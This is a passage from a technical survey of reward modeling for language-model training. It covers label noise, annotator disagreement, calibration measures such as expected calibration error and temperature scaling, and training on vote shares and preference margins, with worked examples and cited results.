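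### When labels are wrong

So far, every vote has counted as a real preference. Annotators also misread responses, overlook errors and click the wrong button. The simplest model of such mistakes assumes that each pair has a correct label and that a fixed share e of the labels, chosen at random, are reversed. If a reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

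When 20 percent of the labels are reversed, a model that is right on 90 percent of true preferences scores 74 percent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The first term counts pairs on which both the model and the label are right, and the second counts pairs on which both are wrong. A perfect model would score only 80 percent.

Reversed labels in a test set shrink the measured differences in accuracy between reward models. If 20 percent of labels are reversed at random, a model that is right on 85 percent of true preferences scores 71 percent, and a real difference of 5 points between two models shrinks to 3. Detecting the smaller difference requires a larger test set.

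The formula fails if the model and the annotators tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. With the same 90 percent true accuracy and 20 percent label errors, the measured score could range from 70 percent, if the model and the annotators never make the same mistake, to 90 percent, if every pair the model gets wrong also has a wrong label. The second case is more worrying for developers because a reward model that has learned its annotators' bias toward a confident tone, for example, scores higher on the test as a result.

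Some recent work drops the assumption of a single error rate. *CleanRM* (2026) studies feedback on single responses and gives each response its own probability of being labeled negative if it is actually good, and of being labeled positive if it is actually bad. This is more realistic, since a subtle bug in a program is easier to miss than rudeness in a reply, but it requires estimating far more quantities.

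Errors in the training labels don't limit accuracy in the same way as errors in the test labels. A reward model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, because random training errors partly cancel out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B learned from deliberately corrupted HelpSteer2 labels. Systematically shifting the labels did little damage, with average RewardBench scores between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for clean labels. Random labels were more harmful, but accuracy fell gradually as their share increased. Scores on safety pairs were affected least, perhaps because those preferences are clearer.

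### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Nobody knows the true error rate of the public datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated it as the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
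|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These estimates can't all be rates of reversed labels. If 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data were random reversals, no model could match more than 61 percent of them. But Meta's helpfulness model matched 72 percent of the held-out helpfulness labels and 71 percent of the harmlessness labels.

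The high figures are likely due to Pan and colleagues scoring single responses instead of pairs. The three datasets with low estimates contain direct ratings, such as a helpfulness score or a severity level. Anthropic's data and SHP, which is based on votes for Reddit comments, record which of two responses did better. A mediocre answer beats a bad one but loses to a good one, so a classifier given only the mediocre answer can't predict whether it was chosen. The tool may therefore flag the label even if the annotator compared the two responses correctly.

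The low estimates can instead undercount errors. A tool of this kind can detect a label that clashes with a pattern in the data, but not a mistake that annotators make consistently, because the mistake is then part of the pattern. A language model's labels, like those in UltraFeedback, may look clean because they are consistently biased.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Treating disagreement as random label reversals is reasonable only if each comparison has a correct answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most disagreement reflects differences in what people want from a response. They obtained the individual annotations for two datasets that had previously been public only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five, including the samples that Nvidia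 had excluded for high disagreement. Most of the prompts come from real users.

The researchers called a pair disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

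Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the most common causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
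| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed six factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and the two responses reflected different but sensible readings of the request. One described itself as a reliable database server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

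Labelers can have a real difference of opinion about two summaries even when one contains a factual error. Stiennon and colleagues show a post by a bride who is anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary wrongly claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out most of what troubles her. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example because it was hard. Labelers can weigh accuracy and coverage differently even when they follow the same instructions.

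Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence over 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from personal preferences, not annotator errors. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. Their list of causes has no category for careless or tired annotators, and its "errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses. If one answer is long and the other short, a reader can easily attribute the disagreement to length even if one annotator wasn't paying attention. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. A more direct test would show the same pairs to the same annotators again a few weeks later. Annotators with a settled taste for short answers would repeat their choices more often than careless ones.

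### How reward models score disputed pairs

If annotators are divided, a reward model should give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They report that the models favoured the response they ranked higher about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs with high agreement.

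However, the gap was usually somewhat smaller on disputed pairs. One model was trained on the annotators' combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings. Its average gap was 1.57 points on pairs with high agreement, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, or 85 percent of the gap on high-agreement pairs. The gap therefore reflected some of the disagreement, but least where the opposing preferences were strong.

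Chance in the choice of annotators may explain part of this similarity. Suppose that 84 percent of people prefer one response in every pair in a dataset. If four random people judge each pair, at least one will dissent on about half of the pairs. Those pairs would look disputed and the rest would look agreed, even though the same share of people prefer one response in both groups, and a perfect reward model would give both groups the same reward gap. Some disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are probably of this kind. Chance is a less convincing explanation for pairs on which people strongly preferred opposite responses.

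The models also scored one response higher when most annotators saw no difference. In MultiPref, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 84 percent on pairs where annotators agreed on the better response, and 76 percent on ties.

A reward model may score differences in taste as differences in quality. If 55 percent of users like detailed answers and 45 percent like brief ones, a large reward gap between the two pushes the policy to write detailed answers for everyone. Validation accuracy would not reveal the problem, because always predicting the majority preference matches the most individual votes.

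### Does it help to drop disputed pairs?

Labels on disputed pairs are unreliable, but removing them from the training data may not improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally lowered accuracy. Their labelers had marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were in each choice. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labels from people who often disagreed with other labelers didn't help either.

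This makes sense if the errors are mostly random, because the network then gains more from seeing extra posts and summaries than it loses to the errors. The researchers did filter the validation data they used to choose between reward models, keeping only labels above a confidence threshold. They set each labeler's threshold at the level where they expected the labeler to agree with the researchers' own choices 80 percent of the time. Filtering a test set like this raises the highest accuracy a model can reach on it and makes differences between models easier to see.

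Gooding and Mansoor asked which pairs are most useful for a fixed amount of data. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from TL;DR comparisons with more than one vote. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the range of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other pairs.

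The reward model trained on comparisons with the full range of agreement among annotators was the most accurate, and the one trained on comparisons with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
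|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model learned most about factual consistency from summary pairs with high annotator agreement, and most about coherence and relevance from pairs covering the full range of agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. They propose generating easy pairs automatically and saving human judgments for the harder ones.

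The experiment is small, however, and some of the differences in the table may be due to the particular pairs in each set. The random sample and the full-range set had a similar spread of agreement, yet the random sample's correlation with factual consistency was twice as high. Each training set also had only 2,000 pairs, about the minimum that the reward models of Gao and colleagues needed to learn much. The advantage of high-agreement or mixed data could be smaller with 50,000 pairs.

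Removing labels seems to help when they are mistakes. Pan and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels in three datasets and trained small reward models with a method called SelectiveRM, which ignores responses whose labels conflict with those of similar responses. They then tested the models on unaltered labels. SelectiveRM raised the share of variation that the reward model explained from 8.7 percent with ordinary training to 30.8 percent on HelpSteer, and from 64.2 to 77.2 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF. The method worked best when the share of data it kept was close to the share of labels the researchers had not reversed.

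In this experiment, every label that conflicted with its neighbours because it had been reversed was wrong by construction. In real data, a conflicting label may be a mistake, or it may come from someone who likes short answers in a dataset where most annotators like long ones. SelectiveRM would tend to discard both kinds, as would any filter that relies on agreement alone. The annotators who curated data for Liu and colleagues also checked facts, so they had grounds other than disagreement for calling a label wrong.

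## Calibration: whether the predicted probabilities match human choices

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Among all pairs where the model gives one response a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people should choose that response about 70 percent of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure this, so *From Approximation to Emergence* lists calibration as a separate check, alongside held-out accuracy and the behaviour of the resulting policy.

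### Why the loss should give calibrated probabilities

When 70 percent of people prefer one response to another, a prediction of 70 percent gives the lowest Bradley-Terry loss over many of their choices, and the same holds for any other share. With unlimited data, a network would therefore predict the true share for every pair, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the true scores and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

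In principle, one label per pair is enough for a reward model to learn calibrated probabilities, because the model gives similar score gaps to similar pairs. If it gives 1,000 pairs the same score gap, and people chose the higher-scoring response in 700 of them, the loss over those pairs is lowest when the model predicts that choice with a probability of 70 percent.

Real datasets contain few pairs of any one kind. Suppose the majority preference has a true share of 70 percent for every kind of pair, but the network is trained on only three pairs of each kind and fits their labels perfectly. By chance, all three labels match the majority preference for 34 percent of the kinds, and the network predicts 100 percent for them. For another 3 percent, all three labels go against the majority, and it predicts 0 percent. The predictions still average 70 percent, but many are far too extreme.

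Repeated passes over the data make overconfidence worse. During the first pass, every pair is new to the network, so each update also lowers the loss on unseen pairs, on average. From the second pass on, the network has already learned from each label, and further updates increasingly fit quirks of the training set. The InstructGPT team's validation loss rose over several epochs, which is consistent with overconfidence, but the team did not report calibration.

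### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

For example, suppose a reward model gives its preferred response a 90 percent chance in 60 test pairs and a 60 percent chance in another 40. People chose that response in 48 of the 60 pairs, or 80 percent, and in 24 of the 40, or 60 percent. The model is 10 percentage points too confident in the larger group and perfectly calibrated in the smaller one, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

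Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If 1,000 pairs fall evenly into the five bins between 50 and 100 percent, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.02. With 5,000 pairs, the figure is about 0.01.

### Temperature scaling

A common fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every reward gap by the same number, the temperature. In the example, a prediction of 90 percent corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and the observed 80 percent corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Dividing 2.20 by a temperature of about 1.58 gives 1.39. The same temperature shrinks the gap in the smaller group from 0.41 to 0.26.

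| Group | Observed frequency | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 40 pairs | 60% | 60% | 56% |

The ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.015, but the model is now underconfident on the 40 pairs that it had predicted correctly. In practice, a developer would choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Here that temperature is about 1.55, which leaves the model slightly overconfident on the first group and still underconfident on the second. Accuracy stays at 72 percent at any temperature, because dividing the gaps by a positive number doesn't change which response scores higher.

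Platt scaling, another common method, adds a constant to the rescaled gap before converting it to a probability. For preference pairs this constant has to be zero, because swapping the two responses must turn a prediction of 70 percent into one of 30 percent.

Repairing both groups would require a correction that shrinks large gaps more than small ones. This can produce good probabilities, but they no longer correspond to one score per response. If A outscores B by 1.1 and B outscores C by 1.1, then A must outscore C by 2.2. If a correction reduced that large gap to 1.39 and left the two smaller ones alone, no set of scores could reproduce all three gaps. A developer who needs scores to train a policy can therefore apply a temperature, but has to deal with uneven errors by training the reward model differently.

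### Why pairs must count in both orders

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first. If a researcher checks calibration by grouping pairs into bins according to the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, its observed win rate is 100 percent in every bin.

In the example, the model gave the chosen response a probability of 90 percent in 48 pairs, 10 percent in 12, 60 percent in 24 and 40 percent in 16. These predictions average 65 percent, so the calculation gives an ECE of 0.35 instead of 0.06. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that only a model that was always right and completely certain could score zero with this calculation.

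Researchers can avoid the mistake in two ways. Shen and colleagues enter every pair twice, once in each order, with the label 1 when the chosen response comes first and 0 when it comes second. The bin at 90 percent then holds the 48 pairs that the model ranked correctly and, in reversed order, the 12 that it ranked incorrectly, which gives the correct observed frequency of 48 out of 60. Alternatively, a researcher can take the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and count how often the model ranked the pair correctly. Both methods give an ECE of 0.06.

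If each pair is counted in both orders, the plot of observed frequency against predicted probability is symmetric around 50 percent. An overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, because observed frequencies are lower than predicted for predictions above 50 percent and higher than predicted for those below it.

The problem is easy to overlook because it comes from how software stores the data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which covers control tasks rather than language, describes a dataset in which the second item is always preferred, so its calibration plots cover only half of the range from 0 to 100 percent.

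### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Bai and colleagues ran an early calibration check on language data in 2022. They held out 35 percent of their comparisons instead of the usual 5, grouped the held-out pairs by reward gap, and compared the accuracy in each group with the value predicted by the logistic function. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

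Their models trained for a single epoch on a large dataset, which favours calibration. The dataset also excluded comparisons where workers marked the weakest level of preference. The good calibration therefore applies to pairs with a fairly clear winner, and the models would probably be overconfident on the closer pairs.

A reward model can be calibrated on average and still be confidently wrong about a particular kind of pair. Bai and colleagues tested their models on hand-written comparisons, including one in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the first reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the second, it gives a detailed explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second reply much higher, although the first is the correct choice in the test. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because the hand-written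 text differed too much from the model-written responses in the training data.

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) found a clearer problem with mixing datasets. They trained reward models on five sets of human preferences, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, summaries, factual questions and open conversation. Models trained on the mixture generally had a higher ECE than models trained on a single dataset, even where their accuracy was similar. They found that ordinary training gave some pairs extreme reward gaps, which they call "over-rewarding". The reward models they later used to improve a policy still had a small ECE, between 0.01 and 0.03.

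Calibration errors can be much larger when the test pairs come from another source. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and measured an ECE of 0.183 on RewardBench. The two results come from different models and training data, so the change of test set may not explain the whole difference.

### How wrong labels can lower the error

Shen and colleagues then randomly reversed 30 percent of the UltraFeedback training labels for a model based on Llama-2-7B-chat. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086, and it kept about 94 percent of its original accuracy on UltraFeedback's held-out pairs.

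Reversed labels pull predictions towards 50 percent. If people prefer a response with probability p, a dataset with 30 percent of its labels reversed marks it as chosen with probability 0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.4 × p. Even a response that everyone prefers appears to win only 70 percent of the time, so training penalizes large gaps between the two responses' reward scores.

Training on the altered labels helps only because the original model was overconfident. Suppose it predicts 90 percent for benchmark pairs that it ranks correctly 72 percent of the time. After training on the altered labels, the prediction would drop to about 66 percent (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9). If the ranking stayed the same, the model would go from 18 points overconfident to 6 points underconfident. A model that was calibrated from the start would become worse calibrated.

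When half of the labels are reversed, the training data contain no information about preferences, and all predictions move close to 50 percent. If each pair is counted in both orders, a model that always predicts 50 percent has an expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly zero on any dataset, even though it can't rank any pair. A low ECE is therefore informative only together with the accuracy.

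Predictions moved towards 50 percent sooner for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and for Chatbot Arena votes than for the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic's labels may contain more noise to begin with, though real differences of opinion would have the same effect.

### Ensembles and Bayesian heads

A prediction of 60 percent can mean that people are divided, or that the training data contain too little evidence about pairs of this kind. One score per response can't separate the two cases. Some reward models therefore also estimate how uncertain each score is, and *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of doing this:

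- Twenty small networks score the representation from one frozen language model.
- Eight versions of the language model, each with its own small set of added weights, score the response separately.
- One model scores the response 20 times, with different parts of its last representation switched off at random.
- A Bayesian linear head keeps a probability distribution over the final layer's weights instead of a single set.

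In each case, the spread of the scores gives an interval around the average. Suppose the two beach summaries score 0.6 and 1.4, each plus or minus 0.3. The gap between them could then be from 0.2 to 1.4, so the probability that a labeler prefers the second summary could be from 55 to 80 percent. With more data on similar summaries, this probability range should narrow around the share of people who prefer the second one, which may be close to 50 percent.

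The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so two networks in an ensemble can predict the same preference probability even if one scores both responses 100 points higher. The spread between the networks' scores then wrongly suggests high uncertainty. The researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps scores near zero.

These models were trained on three public datasets, starting from either Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or existing Skywork reward models. They were tested on RewardBench, with each pair counted in both orders. The expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.1, and the four methods were similarly calibrated. No method was consistently best when the ranking also included accuracy and interval width. The Bayesian head led in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks on UltraFeedback.

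The errors are low partly because of how the team chose its training settings. For each method, they excluded settings whose ECE on held-out UltraFeedback pairs exceeded 0.05, then picked the best remaining one by other criteria. Developers can therefore find settings whose calibration carries over reasonably well to another test set, but a reward model trained without such a check might not do as well.

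*RewardUQ* leaves the effect of model size unclear. In its calibration plots, the smaller of two models made predictions closer to 50 percent, but was slightly overconfident when it predicted a clear preference. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the shrinking benefit of larger models to their greater overconfidence. The two remarks may concern different quantities, the first being the predicted probabilities and the second a ranking score that depends on whether the intervals of two responses overlap. Zeng and colleagues also found no steady trend with size. With ordinary training on mixed data, the ECE was 0.018 at 1.4 billion parameters, 0.015 at 2.8 billion and 0.028 at 7 billion, and a 13-billion-parameter model was slightly better calibrated than the 7-billion one.

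### Choosing the best of four

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where the choice is among four responses. It used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Each response's probability is its strength, the exponential of its reward score, divided by the total strength of all four. If the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the strengths are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, and the first response has a 71 percent chance of being the best. The appendix prints the formula with reward scores in place of strengths, presumably as shorthand, since raw scores can be negative.

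The researchers evaluated the leaderboard models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and left out the category of prompts with several right answers. They pooled all four predictions for every prompt, sorted them into ten bins and computed the ECE. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings did not match completely. The link was strongest for the focus and safety categories and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because a response can be more or less safe or relevant, so confidence can follow its quality, whereas a single small error makes a mathematical answer wrong.

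Part of the overall link between accuracy and calibration may be arithmetic. If two reward models both average 90 percent confidence in their top choice, but one is right 86 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, their calibration errors are at least 4 and 20 points. So when models have similar confidence, the more accurate one will often look better calibrated.

Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on choices among several responses. In an example adapted from Thies and colleagues, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts that each is the favourite of 33 percent of people. But A and C are each the favourite of 42 percent, and B of 17 percent.

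Because RewardBench 2 tests correctness rather than agreement with people, it can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one of two answers contains a subtle error, 75 percent of annotators choose the one without it, and a reward model correctly predicts this share. On a test set of such pairs, the model would pick the correct answer every time, but with only 75 percent confidence. Its ECE would be 0.25 even though it predicted human choices perfectly.

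### Three meanings of calibration

ECE computed from single labels measures whether predictions are right on average over a group of pairs, which is a weaker property than matching the vote share on each pair. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred response a 75 percent chance of winning in each of 100 pairs. Annotators unanimously agree with the model's ranking on 50 pairs and split evenly on the other 50. With one vote per pair, the model's preferred response wins about 75 times, so the ECE is close to zero, even though each prediction is 25 points away from the vote share.

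Researchers need several votes per pair to measure this kind of error directly. With few votes, the measured share of annotators who prefer a response is imprecise. For example, if four annotators each have a 75 percent chance of preferring one response, they will split evenly or favour the other 26 percent of the time.

The average loss on held-out pairs gives some indirect evidence even when each pair has only one vote. In this example, the model that predicts 75 percent for every pair has a loss of 0.56, while a model that predicted 100 percent for the unanimous pairs and 50 percent for the divided ones would have a loss of 0.35. Both have an ECE of zero. But the loss alone can't show how much of the 0.56 is avoidable, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real dataset.

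The difference matters because reward models score the two responses in some disputed pairs far apart. Among pairs with the same predicted probability, such a model can be too confident on the disputed ones and too cautious on the clear ones, and still have a low ECE. Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and colleagues (2025) that instead trains a set of reward functions so that their combined prediction matches the share of annotators who chose each response.

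*InfAlign* (2024), a method for training policies whose responses will later go through a selection step such as best-of-n, uses "calibration" in a different sense. It replaces a response's reward with its rank among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that outscores 90 out of 100 samples gets a calibrated reward of 0.9, whatever its raw score.

This kind of calibration doesn't measure how many people would prefer the response. A response ranked at 0.9 may be only slightly better than one at 0.5 if the policy's answers are all similar. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranks. Ranks give all prompts a common scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not, but the scale is relative to the policy's answers, so a response at 0.9 is still bad if the policy always answers that prompt badly.

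### Does better calibration give a better policy?

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They compared ordinary training on the five mixed datasets with MORE, a method that adjusts each dataset's weight in every batch to limit the growth of dataset-specific gaps. They used each reward model to choose the best of four responses from Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained Alpaca on the chosen responses. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies.

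| Reward model's size | Accuracy, ordinary → MORE | ECE, ordinary → MORE | GPT-4 preferred the MORE policy | GPT-4 preferred the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 64.8% → 64.3% | 0.018 → 0.011 | 44% | 34% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.6% → 65.9% | 0.015 → 0.008 | 45% | 34% |
| 7 billion | 72.4% → 72.3% | 0.028 → 0.014 | 45% | 32% |

The reward models trained with MORE had slightly lower accuracy but also lower expected calibration error (ECE), and GPT-4 preferred the policies trained with them at all three sizes. In another experiment with the 7-billion-parameter models, lower ECE again went with better policies. Zeng and colleagues conclude that calibration predicts how well a reward model will improve a policy.

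Better calibration can't itself have caused the improvement, however, because choosing the best of four responses uses only their order. Dividing all the reward gaps by a temperature could have halved the ECE without changing any choice. MORE must have changed which of Alpaca's responses ranked first, a change that accuracy on the test pairs did not reflect. A lower ECE may be a sign of such a change. The differences in ECE are also small enough for chance to matter, and only one language model judged the policies.

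Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between reward scores, so calibration can affect it directly. If two responses start out equally common and the penalty strength β is 1, the best policy favours the higher-scoring one exactly as often as the reward model predicts that people do. The policy therefore reproduces the division among people if the reward model is calibrated, and gives the minority's choice less often if it is overconfident. That is a fault if the developer wants to preserve a difference in taste, but not if the minority's choice contains a factual error that a quarter of annotators missed.

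Raising β has the same effect on the policy as a temperature, so it can correct general overconfidence but not uneven errors. Uneven errors are therefore more likely to affect the policy, but there is little published evidence of this. Zeng and colleagues tested only the selection method and write that other training methods need further study. *RewardUQ* trained no policies, and Thies and colleagues leave the question to future work.

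Calibration also lets developers predict how much people will like a policy. With a calibrated reward model, a response that scores one point higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons. Bai and colleagues used this relationship to interpret rewards during training, but they warn that it holds only within the range of scores they had checked and for people like their crowdworkers. As training pushed rewards much higher, the predictions became unreliable. Good calibration on ordinary responses is weak evidence of good calibration on the unusual ones that a heavily trained policy produces.

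Other uses depend on the probabilities more directly. When Liu and colleagues curated their preference data, they collected more new pairs of a given kind if the reward model's prediction was uncertain, so an overconfident model would have led them to collect fewer pairs where more were needed. Developers may also want to block a response, or send a prompt to a stronger model, when the first answer is probably poor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that these uses require an extra step to convert rewards into probabilities, because a single reward score is not a probability. Preference pairs alone aren't enough for this conversion, so developers also need responses that people have individually judged as acceptable or not.

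## Training on vote shares, ties and strength of preference

Most training data does not show whether all ten annotators preferred the winner or only six did, or whether they called it "slightly better" or "significantly better". It usually leaves out ties too. Datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 record more detail, and researchers have changed the loss in several ways to use it.

### Vote shares as targets

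The simplest change replaces the chosen-or-rejected label with p, the vote share of response A. With the gap now meaning A's score minus B's, the loss becomes:

loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

The loss for training on vote shares is the ordinary loss averaged over the individual votes. Its slope with respect to the reward gap between responses A and B is σ(gap) − p, where p is the share of annotators who prefer A. Training therefore stops widening the gap once the predicted probability equals the vote share. If 70 percent of annotators prefer A, that happens at a gap of 0.85. Training on the majority label instead uses the same target as if every annotator had preferred A.

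| Reward gap | Loss with a 70 percent vote share | Loss with a majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.02 |

Training on majority votes makes a reward model overconfident about individual choices. If 70 percent of people prefer A, a majority of three annotators picks A 78 percent of the time, and a majority of five picks it 84 percent of the time. A network trained on such majorities would learn these higher figures even from unlimited pairs. Training on one randomly chosen vote per pair would avoid this bias, because that vote favors A 70 percent of the time. Majority votes make test labels more reliable, but they are poor targets for a model meant to predict individual choices.

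Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and on vote shares. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25. Each cell in the table gives the result for majority labels first and vote shares second.

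| Training data | Parameters | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE votes Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 58.6% → 44.7% | 0.310 → 0.264 | 0.288 → 0.248 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 73.5% → 72.2% | 0.198 → 0.204 | 0.241 → 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 64.8% → 69.1% | 0.252 → 0.222 | 0.291 → 0.276 |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 68.6% → 71.3% | 0.270 → 0.239 | 0.310 → 0.262 |
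| MultiPref | 8 billion | 69.0% → 72.6% | 0.244 → 0.203 | 0.275 → 0.234 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 85.1% → 87.1% | 0.141 → 0.130 | 0.235 → 0.248 |

Training on vote shares improved the Brier score in most cases but had mixed effects on accuracy. On the PPE votes, accuracy changed by at most one point in either direction. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the clearest evidence for better calibration comes from the smaller MultiPref model, whose score improved although it ranked fewer RewardBench pairs correctly. However, that model did worse than guessing on RewardBench. PersonalLLM's votes come from ten existing reward models, so its vote shares do not reflect human preferences.

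Developers who have only majority labels can get part of the benefit by correcting the model's confidence after training. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested this on a classifier of cyberbullying severity trained on majority labels. A correction fitted to those same labels closed about half the gap between the classifier's Brier score and the best possible score.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing uses the same formula but gives every pair the same target, such as 90 percent for the chosen response. It needs no extra annotation and keeps the gaps finite, since a target of 90 percent gives the lowest loss at a gap of 2.20. However, it treats unanimous and evenly split pairs the same way. A developer also has to choose the target without knowing how many labels are unreliable. Pan and colleagues' noise estimates range from 1 to 48 percent across datasets.

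In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reversing 30 percent of the labels at random roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE). On average, this reversal produces the same loss as smoothing the labels with a target of 70 percent. Smoothing might reduce accuracy less, because it adds no wrong labels for the network to memorize.

Real vote shares should do better than a fixed target, and they did when *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared them on photographs labelled by many people. Calibration error was 0.019 with the annotators' actual distribution and 0.082 with majority labels. Label smoothing also did substantially worse than the actual distribution on similar measures. Presenting the distribution to the network as fractions or as individual labels made little difference, except that individual labels worked better when each image had only a few annotators.

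### Margins and weights for strong preferences

Many datasets have few votes per pair but do record how strongly each annotator preferred the winner. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap between the chosen and rejected scores:

loss = −log σ(gap − m)

In one version, m was 3 when the chosen response was "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A "significantly better" pair with a score gap of 2 then has a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.13 if m were 0, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart almost as if the model had ranked the pair incorrectly.

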